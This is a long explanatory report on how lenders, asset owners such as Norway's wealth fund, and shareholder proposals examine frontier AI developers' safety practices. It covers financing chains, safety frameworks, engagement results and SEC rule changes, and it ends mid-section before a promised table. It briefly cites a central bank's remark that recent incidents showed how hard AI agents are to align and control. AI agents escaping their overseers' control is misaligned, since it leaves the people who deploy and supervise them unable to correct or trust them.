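# Lender and investor due diligence on AI safety practices

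## How AI development is financed and what due diligence covers

Due diligence is the checking that lenders and investors do before they commit money to a company, and repeat while the money is committed. Banks and fund managers have long examined accounts, contracts, lawsuits and pollution. AI safety practices are a newer subject for them. These practices are what a frontier AI developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) does to prevent severe harm from those models.

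Due diligence matters because AI spending has outgrown what technology companies can pay from their own earnings. In *Financing the AI boom*, a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), whose members are central banks, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) expected companies to turn from operating cash flow to debt, with private lenders outside the banking system supplying a fast-growing share. Lenders and investors can ask questions in return for their money, but how far the answers bind a party depends on its place in the financing chain.

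### The financing chain

Outside money reaches frontier AI mainly as share capital, corporate bonds and project loans:

- Shareholders → share capital → AI developers and big technology companies
- Bond buyers → corporate bonds → big technology companies
- Banks and private lenders → project loans → project company → data center
- AI tenant → rent → project company → interest and repayments → banks and private lenders

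Share capital is money that a company never has to repay. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, raised $65 billion from private investors in May 2026. It listed on Nasdaq in November, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each for about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) gives a lower figure of $81.3 billion because it leaves out the extra shares that the underwriters, the banks running the sale, had an option to buy. Both figures exceed the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June.

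Shareholders can vote on directors and shareholder proposals, and they have a claim on whatever remains after the company has paid its creditors. Their voting power may not be proportional to their investment, because some companies have dual-class shares, where some shares, usually the founders', carry more votes than others. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) pointed out that trades after the offering took place between investors and did not change what Anthropic had raised. So a fund that declines to buy in the offering withholds money from the developer, but one that sells its shares a week later takes no money back and at most helps lower the price at which the company can next sell shares.

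Corporate bonds mostfinance the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centers, such as Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Several of them now spend more than their businesses bring in. Moltzen (2026), in *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge*, put Amazon's operating cash flow for the quarter ending in September at $42.4 billion and its purchases of property and equipment at $77.3 billion, a gap of roughly $35 billion. Bond buyers help to fill such gaps. They receive fixed interest, get their principal back on a set date and rank ahead of shareholders if the company fails, but they have no vote. The bonds of highly rated companies also usually contain few covenants, which are promises by the borrower that give lenders specified rights if broken. Most of the bonds that hyperscalers issued in 2025 run for more than five years, according to BIS's *Financing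 the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), and a buyer who becomes concerned in that time can sell but can seldom demand changes from the company. The proceeds generally go into the company's common funds, so the buyer of an Amazon bond cannot tell whether the money pays for a warehouse or for computing capacity that an AI developer will use.

Project finance is lending to a single project, repaid mainly from that project's income. In the structure BIS describes, sponsors set up and put some equity into a project company, a separate legal entity that will own the data center. The project company borrows the rest through private placements, which are sales of debt to a small number of professional investors. A hyperscaler typically takes a minority stake, signs a long lease or commits to buy the computing capacity, and may add guarantees. Its payments cover the interest and principal. The hyperscaler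 gets to use the data center while most of the debt stays off its balance sheet, which is why BIS calls the arrangement "shadow borrowing".

Project lenders have the most detailed rights of anyone in the chain. They usually have security over the building and its equipment, a first claim on the rent, a long list of covenants and a right to regular information. But their contract is with the project company, and the safety practices that matter are those of the AI tenant, the company that leases the data center or buys its computing capacity to train or run models. Sometimes a hyperscaler holds the lease and resells the capacity to a developer. A lender who wanted a promise about AI safety would then need it passed down through two further contracts that the lender is not a party to.

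The bank that negotiates a loan may also not keep it. The Decoder's *Building AI data centers is becoming a stress test for banks*, citing the Financial Times, reports that JPMorgan and MUFG spent months trying to spread a $38 billion loan package for Oracle-linked data centers in Texas and Wisconsin among more lenders. Individual banks were reaching their internal limits on lending to one kind of borrower, and some tried to sell their loans at a discount. Banks were also exploring risk transfers, in which a bank keeps the loan on its books and pays a credit fund or insurer to bear part of the loss from any default. After such a deal, much of the loss could fall on a fund that had no part in the original checks.

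Some of the money that suppliers invest in AI developers comes back to them as sales. Fortune (2026) reported a BIS warning about hyperscalers that buy stakes in AI developers, which in turn commit to years of purchases of chips or computing power from the same hyperscalers. Anthropic's listing had this feature. Broadcom already supplied Anthropic with computing equipment and offered financing to help it pay the rent, and in November it also bought about $1 billion of the shares, Zinner found. Google bought about $10 billion, which halved the $20 billion of further financing that Anthropic could request from it. Makers of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which AI models run, also guarantee the resale value of chips that serve as collateral when AI companies borrow to buy them, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). A supplier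 that is also a lender and a shareholder probably knows more about a developer than an outside bank does, but it could also lose sales if the developer slows down.

The US Federal Reserve took its first close look at this financing in November 2026. Companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*. Among investment-grade companies (those with high credit ratings) outside the financial sector, advanced computing accounted for about 31% of the debt issued in 2026, up from less than 6% in 2023. The mix now includes private debt, structured credit and project finance, but investment-grade technology companies still issued most of the $680 billion, according to 樊 (2026) in *美联储重磅报告*, published by the Chinese business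 outlet Yicai. Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle together have roughly $800 billion of debt on their balance sheets. They also have more than $1 trillion in leases that have not yet started and more than $2 trillion in purchase commitments and guarantees, all off their balance sheets. The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure, on a broad count that includes utilities and private credit funds, while high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private debt vehicles hold the riskier debt. The Bank of England counts only hyperscalers' bonds and expects them to exceed $305 billion in 2026, around 8% of all investment-grade corporate issuance, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Equity is also a large source of funding. Anthropic raised about $180 billion through a private round in May, its listing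 and a private share sale alongside the listing.

### Safety practices and safety frameworks

For a financier, AI safety practices are things that people inside a company do or fail to do. Staff test a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. Engineers add safeguards, such as filters on dangerous requests and limits on who may use the most capable versions. Security teams protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The company records serious failures and reports them to regulators, customers or the public. A person or committee has the authority to delay a release when tests go badly, even if the delay reduces sales.

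A capability test can be quite specific. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, quotes one from Anthropic's policy. The test was how much a model would help people with a basic scientific education obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, compared with what the same people could achieve with the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year.

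A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. The developer promises to apply specified protections if tests show that a model has reached a threshold. In many frameworks, it also promises to stop work on the model or hold back its release until those protections are ready. The thresholds most often concern help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. OpenAI's framework at the time graded each risk from "low" to "critical". The company would release only models that scored "medium" or below once safeguards were in place, and would continue developing only those at "high" or below.

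METR introduced the concept in 2023. Sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and twelve had done so by March 2025. METR compared the twelve and found that eleven covered the security of model weights, but only eight set conditions for halting a release and only seven for halting development, the commitments that would cost a company most. Incident reporting is not a separate item among the nine common elements METR listed, so a lender who reads only the framework may learn little about it.

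These counts are from early 2025, and companies revise their policies; all twelve provided for changes to their frameworks. METR also noted that there was no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable. A financier can check a developer's conduct against its framework, but the developer wrote the framework and can change it during the life of a loan. Outside groups also publish independent scores of developers, which avoid this problem but have other weaknesses.

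### Three questions due diligence can ask

A lender or investor can examine the same safety practices to judge whether it will be repaid, whether the company's statements are true, and whether the company's conduct harms others. Each question requires different evidence, and a company can do well on one and badly on another.

The repayment question covers shareholders' returns as well as loans, and it depends on financial materiality. A fact is financially material if it is likely to affect a company's value or its ability to repay debt. The same fact can be material to shareholders but hardly material to lenders. For example, suppose a company is worth $100 billion and owes $10 billion, so its shares are worth $90 billion. If a safety scandal cuts the company's value to $60 billion, the shares fall to $50 billion, a loss of 44%, but the lenders can still expect to be repaid in full.

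Market professionals regard AI as a financial risk, though mostly for reasons unrelated to safety practices. In a Federal Reserve survey in September and October 2026, 87% of 23 contacts at banks, funds and advisory firms named AI as a leading risk to financial stability, up from 50% in the spring. EconoTimes reported that they cited uncertain returns on AI spending and a possible fall in AI shares. 樊 adds complex financing and AI-driven cyberattacks to their concerns. Of all these, only the cyberattacks bear on how a developer tests and guards its models.

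Checking whether a company's statements are true is narrower than judging whether its safety practices are good. It means comparing what the company told investors, in its safety framework, share prospectus or answers to a lender, with what its staff did. A developer that openly admits it has no conditions for halting a release passes this check, but one that ignores its own strict written conditions fails.

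Lenders and investors can ask about harm to people outside the deal, even when neither they nor the company would bear any of the loss. Banks already do this for construction projects under the Equator Principles, a voluntary standard for environmental and social risk in project lending. Some pension funds and sovereign wealth funds consider such harm when they refuse to invest in makers of certain weapons.

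Suppose thieves copy the weights of a developer's best model. The developer had promised strong protection against theft in its framework, but managers had left some of the promised controls off to save time.

A lender concerned with repayment adds up the developer's losses from the theft, including lost customers, competition from rivals who now run the same model, and perhaps a regulator's order to pause sales. If the developer can still pay for its computing capacity, the loan is sound. An investor concerned with the truth of the company's statements wants to know who switched off the controls and what the company kept telling the market afterwards. For that investor, the failure began when the statement became false, and it would be a failure even if no theft had followed. Someone concerned with harm looks at how the thieves use the model. If they remove the safeguards and use it to attack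 hospitals, the patients have no contract with anyone in the financing chain, and the developer may never pay for their injuries.

BIS notes that some of the debt of data-center project companies has investment-grade features because highly rated hyperscalers guarantee it. A lender with such a guarantee expects to be repaid whether or not the AI tenant protects its models, so concern about repayment gives it little reason to read the tenant's safety framework.

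Harm to others can still affect lenders indirectly. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says that recent incidents have illustrated how hard it is to align and control AI agents, and that advances in AI are making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability. If a misused model disabled a bank's payment systems, the guarantee on a data-center loan the bank had made would not cover the loss.

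## What large asset owners ask companies to do about AI

An asset owner is an institution, such as a pension fund or sovereign wealth fund, that invests its own money or its beneficiaries' money. The largest own shares in thousands of companies. If an AI developer's model damages other businesses, these owners may lose money on their shares in those businesses as well as on their shares in the developer. They therefore have a reason to care about harm that a lender with a good guarantee can ignore.

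Norges Bank Investment Management, an arm of Norway's central bank, runs the Government Pension Fund Global, the largest sovereign wealth fund. According to RTÉ's *Norway wealth fund CEO warns just using AI for job cuts risks*, the fund was worth $2.2 trillion in 2026 and owned on average 1.5% of all listed stocks, across about 7,200 companies. In 2023 it was a top-ten investor in Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Nvidia, according to Reuters' *Norway wealth fund to firms* (2023).

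### The Norwegian fund's view on responsible AI

Norges Bank Investment Management published a short text, *Responsible artificial intelligence*, on August 15, 2023. US developers had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House a few weeks earlier. Carine Smith Ihenacho, the fund's chief governance and compliance officer, told Reuters that the commitments were a good start but that proper regulation was still missing, which left a gap for investors to fill.

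Nicolai Tangen, the fund's chief executive, and Smith Ihenacho wrote the text with the fund's corporate governance team. They hold a company's board accountable for how the company develops and uses AI. The board should weigh the competitive gains from new technology against the risks, including risks to wider society, and it needs expertise in proportion to the company's exposure. It should also oversee written AI policies that follow international guidelines, such as the AI Principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

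In Cyprus Mail's *Companies need more AI competency at board level, Norway's wealth fund says* (2024), Smith Ihenacho said that directors as a group should be able to say what the company's AI policy is, whether its uses of AI are high or low risk, and where customers interact with AI. She said a board did not need a dedicated AI expert. A frontier AI developer's board could meet this standard without having read any test results.

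On transparency, Tangen and Smith Ihenacho want companies to be able to explain how they designed, trained and tested their AI systems, and how the systems align with human values and intent. They also want companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI, and to give trusted third parties, such as auditors or regulators, enough information to verify a system and assess its risks. This last request may suit frontier developers best, because an auditor can see test results that would be dangerous to publish.

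Risk management should cover harm to people and society as well as to the business. Companies should evaluate a system's limitations and the possible consequences of its failure, and keep it under effective human oversight. Tangen and Smith Ihenacho want additional controls where a system could pose "particularly severe risks to people, society or business outcomes", but they do not define such a system or name a control. In a safety framework, a capability threshold identifies the systems that need additional controls, and a list of safeguards specifies those controls. Because the request includes neither, a developer with a detailed framework and one with a page of general intentions could both say they comply.

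They also want someone independent to verify a company's AI systems, guidelines and risk processes, and to audit them regularly. This is probably the most valuable request in the text for an outside shareholder, because it is the only one that does not rely on the company's own account. But they do not say who should do the work, to what standard, or whether shareholders should see the findings.

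The text ranks fairly low among the fund's publications. It belongs to a series that Norges Bank Investment Management's *Our views* describes as "point-in-time opinions". The fund makes its formal demands in separate documents. The fund's *Expectation documents* lists eight of them, on subjects such as climate change, human rights and tax, but none about AI alone.

One of the eight, Norges Bank Investment Management's *Consumer interests*, has a section on AI. In it, the fund repeats its demands for human oversight and for extra controls on AI that could pose severe risks. The fund also expects companies to guard against foreseeable misuse of their products, including by third parties, which fits the problem of criminals using a frontier model for cyberattacks. The section leaves out independent verification and audit, and only refers readers to the fund's view on responsible AI for more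 information.

Tangen and Smith Ihenacho expected the fund's approach to evolve, but the fund does not appear to have revised its 2023 text. The opinions Norges Bank Investment Management listed in its report for 2024 covered sustainability ratings, lobbying and reporting standards, and by September 2026 it had added only two that year, on employee share ownership and energy certificates. The text therefore predates the Seoul commitments on safety frameworks. A shareholder can now ask whether a developer kept to its framework, a question that hardly existed in 2023.

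### How investors' texts compare with frontier safety practices

The International Corporate Governance Network (ICGN), a membership body for investors, built its own guide, Neervoort and Rang's *Artificial Intelligence*, on the Norwegian framework. The guide lists ten questions that shareholders can put to a board, including how the board makes sure it knows enough about AI, whether it has discussed how the company's systems were designed, trained and tested, and who would be accountable for an AI controversy. ICGN also expects developers to be open about the data they train on, and any company to disclose a material AI controversy promptly.

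The guide's list of risks mostly fits an ordinary company that uses AI. It covers biased decisions, invented facts, copyright claims, data breaches and faulty tools from suppliers. The closest it comes to a catastrophic risk is a malfunctioning machine that endangers human life. Its requests were new even for ordinary companies. Neervoort and Rang cite a 2022 survey in which 80% of the boards of the Institute of Directors' members had no process for auditing their AI.

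Storebrand Asset Management, a Norwegian fund manager, prefers to approach technology companies jointly with other investors. Its *Update on our collaborative work on human rights* (2024) explains that the issues are complex and the companies are so large and influential that one investor has little chance of making an impact. Storebrand works through a coalition on ethical AI organized by the World Benchmarking Alliance, which ranks companies on social questions. The coalition's members have been engaging companies since September 2022.

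The table sets the Norwegian and ICGN texts against the practices that matter most at a frontier developer.

| Practice | Tangen and Smith Ihenacho | *Consumer interests* | Neervoort and Rang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board accountability | Yes | Yes, for consumer risks generally | Yes |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Only testing in general, and evaluation of a system's limits | Only disclosure of how the company tested its systems | Only a question on whether the board has discussed testing |
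| Safeguards against misuse | Extra controls for severe risks; safeguards against misinformation and deception | Extra controls for severe risks; safeguards against foreseeable misuse | Risk mitigation and human supervision in general |
| Protection of model weights | Only security in general | Only security in general, and protection of consumer data | Only data breaches and information security |
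| Incident reporting | No | Suggested count of data breaches | Prompt disclosure of material AI controversies |
| Conditions for halting development or release | No | No | No general halt rule; a duty to cease, prevent or mitigate harm |
| Independent verification | Yes, with regular audits | No | Audits, but no requirement that they be independent |

The most serious omission is the halt rule. A company that stops a release gives up revenue, and shareholders bear part of that cost, so managers might reasonably wonder whether shareholders would support the decision. Nothing in these texts would reassure them. The texts also omit protection of model weights, and an investor who asks only about "data security" may get an accurate, reassuring answer that covers only customer records.

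This is partly because investors wrote these texts for thousands of companies, most of which buy AI rather than build it. A short supplement for developers would help a lot. A shareholder could ask which of the company's models have reached a threshold in its safety framework, who has the power to stop a release, whether that person has ever used that power, and which outsider has checked the answers. A developer could answer these questions without revealing anything worth stealing.

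### From a published expectation to a sale

If a listed developer quietly stopped testing whether its models could help with biological weapons, the fund could, in principle, use its regular process to notice the change and go as far as selling the shares.

According to its account of sustainability due diligence, Norges Bank Investment Management bases its screening measures on its formal expectation documents and chooses them according to the data that outside providers can supply. It screens companies every quarter, follows news of incidents daily, and may study a subject in more depth if it looks risky. If a company dropped a safety test, the change would be unlikely to show up in a data provider's numbers, so the fund would probably hear of it from a journalist or a whistleblower, if at all.

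Norges Bank Investment Management's *Responsible investment 2025* gives the results of each kind of screening. Staff analyzed 423 companies that were about to enter the fund's share index and rejected 17. Quarterly monitoring covered 695 companies and led to one decision to sell or stay out. Daily news monitoring covered 200 companies and led to 18 such decisions, and deeper studies of 281 companies led to 22. In total, the fund divested from or avoided 58 companies. It now also uses language models to search public information about each new holding within a day of buying it, mostly for signs of problems such as forced labor, corruption or fraud. The fund finds this most useful for small companies in emerging markets, which are very different from frontier AI developers.

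If staff found a problem, they would normally talk to the company. The fund held 3,198 company meetings in 2025, and portfolio managers, who choose which shares to buy and sell, attended 3,078. Governance or sustainability came up at 45% of the meetings they attended. The fund counts these discussions by subject, with 863 meetings on capital management, 422 on climate change, 97 on consumer interests and 16 on data privacy. AI has no category of its own, so the figures do not show how many meetings covered it. Discussions of AI may be counted under consumer interests or among the 150 meetings on "other social topics".

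At 10,873 shareholder meetings in 2025, the fund voted on 108,325 proposals and sided with the board on 94% of them. It publishes its votes five days before each meeting. It can vote against directors who have failed to oversee a serious risk, and did so at 35 companies with heightened sustainability risks. The failure was environmental at 28 of them and social at seven.

Proxy advisers are firms that research shareholder votes and recommend how to cast them. The fund uses research from Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, and ISS carries out its voting instructions, but Norges Bank Investment Management says it always makes the voting decisions itself. An adviser's policy can still matter to an asset owner because many other shareholders follow it. The fund and other asset managers spent three years arguing for simpler executive pay in the United States, and in 2025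 ISS changed its policy to be more favorable to the kind of share awards they wanted. Asset owners could similarly ask advisers to treat a company's abandonment of its safety framework as a reason to oppose its directors.

The fund considers selling its shares in a company only as a last resort, if dialogue fails and the remaining financial risk is significant, so harm to outsiders is not enough on its own. Norway suspended the separate system of ethical exclusions in November 2025. The fund's categories for its 58 divestments in 2025 don't include AI, though 15 are listed under "other".

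The companies the fund sells also tend to be small. By the end of 2024 it had divested from 575 companies on risk grounds, and its combined holdings in them would have been worth about 60 billion kroner, or roughly 0.3% of the fund. Selling its stake in Microsoft or Alphabet would be a much bigger decision, because risk-based divestments must fit within limits on how far the fund's returns may differ from its index. The managers of a very large technology company therefore have little reason to expect the fund to divest.

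### What the AI dialogues covered

Norges Bank Investment Management's *Thematic dialogues in 2024* reports that the fund discussed AI with 15 technology and consumer companies, some that develop AI systems and some that only use them, and with 11 health care companies. Cyprus Mail reported that by then the fund had also shared its view on AI with the boards of 60 of its largest holdings.

The fund's objectives for the 26 companies were modest. Staff were to explain the fund's view, learn how each company governed AI and managed its risks, and encourage it to carry out due diligence. The fund listed both dialogues as ongoing. It did not set the companies a public target, such as commissioning an outside audit by a set date, so it is hard to say what would have counted as failure.

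The fund's report for 2025 gives no count of meetings on AI and no results from these dialogues. Most of its discussion of AI concerns the fund's own use of the technology. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Engaging with companies* also no longer lists thematic dialogues among its types of dialogue. Staff may well have continued to raise AI in ordinary meetings, but outsiders cannot tell how often, or whether any developer changed a safety practice as a result.

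In 2026 Tangen's public remarks on AI were mostly about jobs. In April he urged companies to use AI to "lift everybody up" and warned that layoffs could fuel a backlash, according to RTÉ. That month he also published a view supporting employee share ownership, which he linked to the rise of AI. A spokeswoman told IPE, a trade publication for pension investors, that the view would not change how the fund voted.

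### Whether engagement changes conduct

The fund has studied this question for climate change, where it has pressed companies hardest. In Norges Bank Investment Management's *2025 Climate Action Plan Close Out* (2025), staff reviewed 253 dialogues with high-emitting companies about reaching net zero emissions. They judged that they had met 58% of their objectives at least in part. That figure mixes very different achievements:

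| Objective | Number | Met at least partly | No progress | Too early to assess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convey the fund's expectations | 232 | 83% | 5% | 12% |
| Build a relationship | 145 | 66% | 14% | 20% |
| Understand the company's approach | 249 | 60% | 22% | 18% |
| Improve disclosure | 76 | 26% | 12% | 62% |
| Change a policy or target | 101 | 22% | 39% | 40% |

The first three rows describe what the fund's own staff did or learned. Only the last two describe a change at the company, and their success rate is about 24%. The stated objectives of the AI dialogues are to convey, to understand and then to encourage, and these mostly belong in the first three rows. Readers would therefore learn little about how developers behave from even a very positive report on the dialogues.

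The fund also had the least success with technology companies. It met 29% of its climate objectives in that sector and made no progress on 46%, while in the other sectors with enough cases to compare it met 54% to 68%. Technology companies might respond better to requests about AI, since climate is not the main issue for most of them, or worse, since delaying a model would cost them far more than meeting a climate target.

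A more demanding test compared companies the fund had engaged to similar companies it had not. Of the 59 companies the fund had specifically asked to adopt a net zero target, about 17% (some ten companies) set a science-based target, a higher rate than in the comparison groups. The fund is cautious about attributing the difference to its engagement, since regulators, customers and other investors were pressing the same companies. In one of its examples, a North American steel producer announced a net zero target and a transition plan a few days before a meeting the fund had requested to discuss them. The fund's two months of letters may have prompted the announcement, or the company may already have had it ready.

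Anyone can look up whether a company has a net zero target. The closest AI equivalent would be a published safety framework, which an investor could also count. Checking whether staff follow the framework is much harder. Academic work that the fund cites suggests that this gap between commitments and practice matters. Derrien and colleagues (2024) found that engagement on climate led more companies to adopt targets and disclose their risks, but emissions fell only from companies' own operations and the energy they bought.

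There is also some evidence that votes have an effect. Norges Bank Investment Management reports a study by Fahlenbrach, Rudolf and Wegerich (Wegerich works for the fund). It found that when the fund announced in advance that it would oppose a proposal, total opposition rose by about 3 percentage points on average. Later work found that more directors left in the two years after elections in which the fund had opposed proposals. Three points will seldom defeat a board, but the departures suggest that directors notice who voted against them. It may also be that the fund tends to oppose companies where directors are more likely to leave anyway.

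The fund's dialogue with ThyssenKrupp, a German industrial group, is a better model for engaging companies on AI safety than most of its climate work. In 2021 the fund's board decided that staff should press the company to reduce its risk of corruption. The company commissioned an independent review of its anti-corruption program, and the fund closed the dialogue after the review reached encouraging conclusions in 2024. An investor could treat an AI developer's safety framework in the same way, by raising a specific concern, pursuing it for several years and relying on an outsider's findings.

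Questioning companies about AI would take specialists, because a portfolio manager who asks how a developer tested a model has to know whether the answer is good. When the fund had language models grade the notes of its climate meetings from 2015 to 2024, the meetings its environmental team attended scored 30 percentage points higher for quality of discussion. The fund acknowledges that the team may simply have gone to the more promising meetings.

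### The limits of a minority shareholder

Norges Bank Investment Management states, "As a minority investor, we cannot direct companies to take action". Smith Ihenacho writes in the 2025 report that the fund does not micromanage boards or dictate operational decisions. Whether to delay a model's release is an operational decision that is often urgent, while the fund's dialogues with companies run for years.

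The fund also joins some investor initiatives, but it chooses not to coordinate votes or investment decisions with other shareholders. With a stake of about 1.5%, it therefore has to persuade companies on its own, though publishing its votes early helps. Dual-class shares reduce its influence further. The fund gave multiple share classes as one of its reasons for voting against board recommendations at both Alphabet and Meta in 2024.

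The fund wants the companies it owns to use AI responsibly, but it also wants them to profit from AI, and its mandate is to earn the highest possible return at acceptable risk. In 2023, just before the fund published its expectations about responsible AI, Tangen told Reuters that companies ignoring the technology would be "complete morons". A chief executive who hears both messages from a large shareholder could easily conclude that speed matters more than responsibility.

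## Shareholder proposals on AI risk and how the votes are counted

Shareholders who fail to persuade a company in private meetings can submit a shareholder proposal, a request that the company prints in its meeting papers and puts to a vote. These proposals are usually not binding. Shareholders in the United States now file about twenty a year on AI. Average support for them at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta has fallen below 8%, though the founders' votes at Alphabet and Meta make support among other shareholders look much lower than it is. The federal rule behind the procedure may soon disappear.

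### From filing to vote

Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, requires listed companies to include qualifying shareholder proposals in the proxy statement, the document that tells shareholders what they will vote on. The Congressional Research Service's *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026) traces the rule to 1942. Few shareholders attended meetings in person, and the SEC had concluded that a company misled those who were absent if it knew a proposal was coming and left it out of the proxy statement.

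Shareholders need little money to file a proposal. *Shareholder proposals*, the SEC rule, requires them to have held at least $2,000 of voting shares for three years, $15,000 for two or $25,000 for one. They can't pool their holdings to meet these minimums. Each shareholder may file one proposal per meeting and must offer times to discuss it with the company. The proposal and its supporting argument can't exceed 500 words in total. The deadline is 120 days before the anniversary of the company's last proxy statement. Alphabet filed its last one on April 24, 2026, so proposals for its 2027 meeting are due around December 25, 2026.

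The company can then try to exclude the proposal on any of 13 grounds, and it has the burden of proving that one applies. Two of them could apply to a proposal about frontier safety. A company may exclude a proposal about its "ordinary business operations", and it could argue that testing models is part of those operations. It may also exclude a request that it has already substantially carried out, and a developer with a published safety framework might say it has. Dow Chemical used the ordinary-business argument, among others, against a proposal that it stop making napalm during the Vietnam War. SEC staff sided with the company without saying which ground they accepted, and the dispute reached a federal appeals court in 1970.

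A company that wants to exclude a proposal must send its reasons to the SEC at least 80 days before it files its final proxy statement. Until late 2025, it would also ask for a no-action letter, in which SEC staff said they would not recommend enforcement if the company left the proposal out. These letters were not binding, but in practice they settled most disputes.

If the proposal goes to a vote, the board usually prints its reasons for opposing it alongside the text, and the shareholder or a representative presents it at the meeting. Even a majority vote seldom obliges the company to act, because nearly all proposals are recommendations. The SEC concluded long ago that state law generally prevents shareholders from giving managers orders.

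A company may exclude a proposal on substantially the same subject as a defeated proposal if that proposal won less than 5% on its first vote, less than 15% on its second, or less than 25% on its third or any later vote. Support is measured as a percentage of all votes cast, including the founders'.

### What changed after November 2025

On November 17, 2025, SEC staff said they would stop answering most companies' requests to exclude shareholder proposals for the 2026 season, citing a lack of resources after a government shutdown. A company could still get a letter of no objection by stating that it had a reasonable basis for the exclusion, and staff relied on that statement alone. *The 2026 Proxy Season*, a review by lawyers at Mayer Brown (Zepralka, Perry and colleagues, 2026), counted about 191 exclusion notices, of which 158 received such a letter.

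SEC staff had still offered substantive answers on one question, whether a proposal was improper under state law. SEC Chairman Paul Atkins had suggested in October 2025 that companies could exclude all non-binding proposals on this ground if a lawyer's opinion supported the exclusion. No company tried it that season, according to the SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance's Role* (2026). In that statement, dated August 14, 2026, the staff announced that they would no longer answer exclusion requests of any kind or send letters of no objection.

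The wave of exclusions that investor advocates had feared did not come. According to *SEC Hangs Up Its Whistle on Shareholder Proposals* (Hunter, 2026), the law firm Freshfields found that 66% of known proposals had reached proxy statements by mid-June 2026, up from 59% a year earlier. Lawsuits are probably part of the reason. Shareholders brought six over exclusions that season, and five ended in their favor. But the 66% is a share of a smaller total, since shareholders submitted about 789 proposals in 2026, down from 951.

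The change seems to have mattered a great deal at Amazon. In 2025 the company tried to exclude twelve proposals. Staff agreed that it could exclude five, shareholders withdrew three, and four went to a vote. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven and none reached a vote, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). If a third had reached a vote, as in 2025, Amazon's shareholders would have voted on about two more proposals. Alphabet gave notice of only one exclusion in 2026, and Meta gave notice of none.

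On September 16, 2026, the SEC (2026) proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8. The agency argues that the rule exceeds the SEC's legal authority and may have discouraged states from writing their own laws on shareholder proposals. State law, or a company's own governing documents where state law allows, would then determine which proposals a company must print. About 65% of the companies in the S&P 500 index were incorporated in Delaware in 2024, so Delaware's law would matter most.

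A second change would make it harder to get around an exclusion. A shareholder could still raise the excluded proposal at the meeting, but managers could vote the shares of everyone who had returned a proxy card, except those who had ticked a box to stop them. Many shareholders will probably never notice the box. WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Shareholder Proposal Rule and Other Proxy Modernization Amendments* (2026) notes that managers would first have to describe the proposal briefly and say how they would vote.

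Comments closed on November 20. In *Lobby Day*, McRitchie (2026) called on Congress to oppose the change and warned that a final vote could come before the 2027 season. Zepralka and colleagues, writing before the SEC published its plan, thought any new rule was unlikely to take effect by then. The current rule remains in force for now, but shareholders cannot appeal to SEC staff if a company excludes their proposal.

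### What the AI proposals asked for

Glass Lewis puts average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta at 21.4% in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. The number of proposals reached double digits for the first time in 2026. The table combines Glass Lewis's results with those in *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis based on the company's official filing.

| Subject | Request | Support in 2026 | Same request in 2025 |
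|---|---|---|---|
| Data sourcing | Report on risks from improper use of outside data in AI | Alphabet 12.3%; Meta 10.2% | Alphabet 12.4%; Meta 9.9% |
| Energy and climate | Report on how data centers affect climate targets | Amazon 18.4%; Alphabet 7.4%; Meta 6.9% | Amazon 20.1%; Alphabet 8.2% |
| Water | Report on water use in AI development | Alphabet 1.5% | |
| Misinformation | Report on risks from AI-generated misinformation | Alphabet 9.3% | |
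| Human rights | Report on gaps in control over customer and user data | Alphabet 6.0% | |
| Board oversight | Make the audit committee responsible for AI | Alphabet 3.7% | |
| Workforce | Set up a worker-oriented advisory council on AI | Amazon 0.001% | |

The ten results for 2026 average 7.6%, the same as Glass Lewis's overall figure, so the table probably covers every proposal Glass Lewis counted. None of the ten proposals asked about catastrophic risk, tests for dangerous capabilities, protection of model weights or conditions for halting a release. Zepralka and colleagues reviewed AI proposals across the whole US market and do not mention frontier safety testing either. The closest subject they list is military and dual-use AI.

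So these votes provide almost no evidence of how shareholders would respond to a request about frontier safety. A low vote for a report on water use doesn't mean that investors are content with how Alphabet tests its models, which nobody appears to have asked them about.

### Support among shareholders other than the founders

Alphabet and Meta both have share classes with unequal voting rights. Alphabet's Class A shares carry one vote each, and its Class B shares, which insiders hold almost entirely, carry ten. A third class, which makes up 45% of all the shares, carries no votes. According to Glass Lewis, founders held less than 20% of the economic value at either company at the time of the 2026 meetings, but they held 52.9% of the votes at Alphabet and 60.8% at Meta, so no proposal could pass if they opposed it.

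A short calculation gives the support among everyone else. Let *p* be the reported support, *f* the founders' share of all votes, and *t* the turnout, meaning the share of all votes that shareholders actually cast. If the founders cast all their votes against a proposal, support among the other voters is

*p* × *t* ÷ (*t* − *f*).

Turnout matters because the uncast votes belong almost entirely to outsiders. At Alphabet, shareholders cast about 12.37 billion of 14.18 billion possible votes on each proposal, or 87%. Another 4% were broker non-votes, which occur when a client gives no instructions, because the broker may then vote only on routine matters such as the choice of auditor. The table assumes that turnout at Meta was also 87%.

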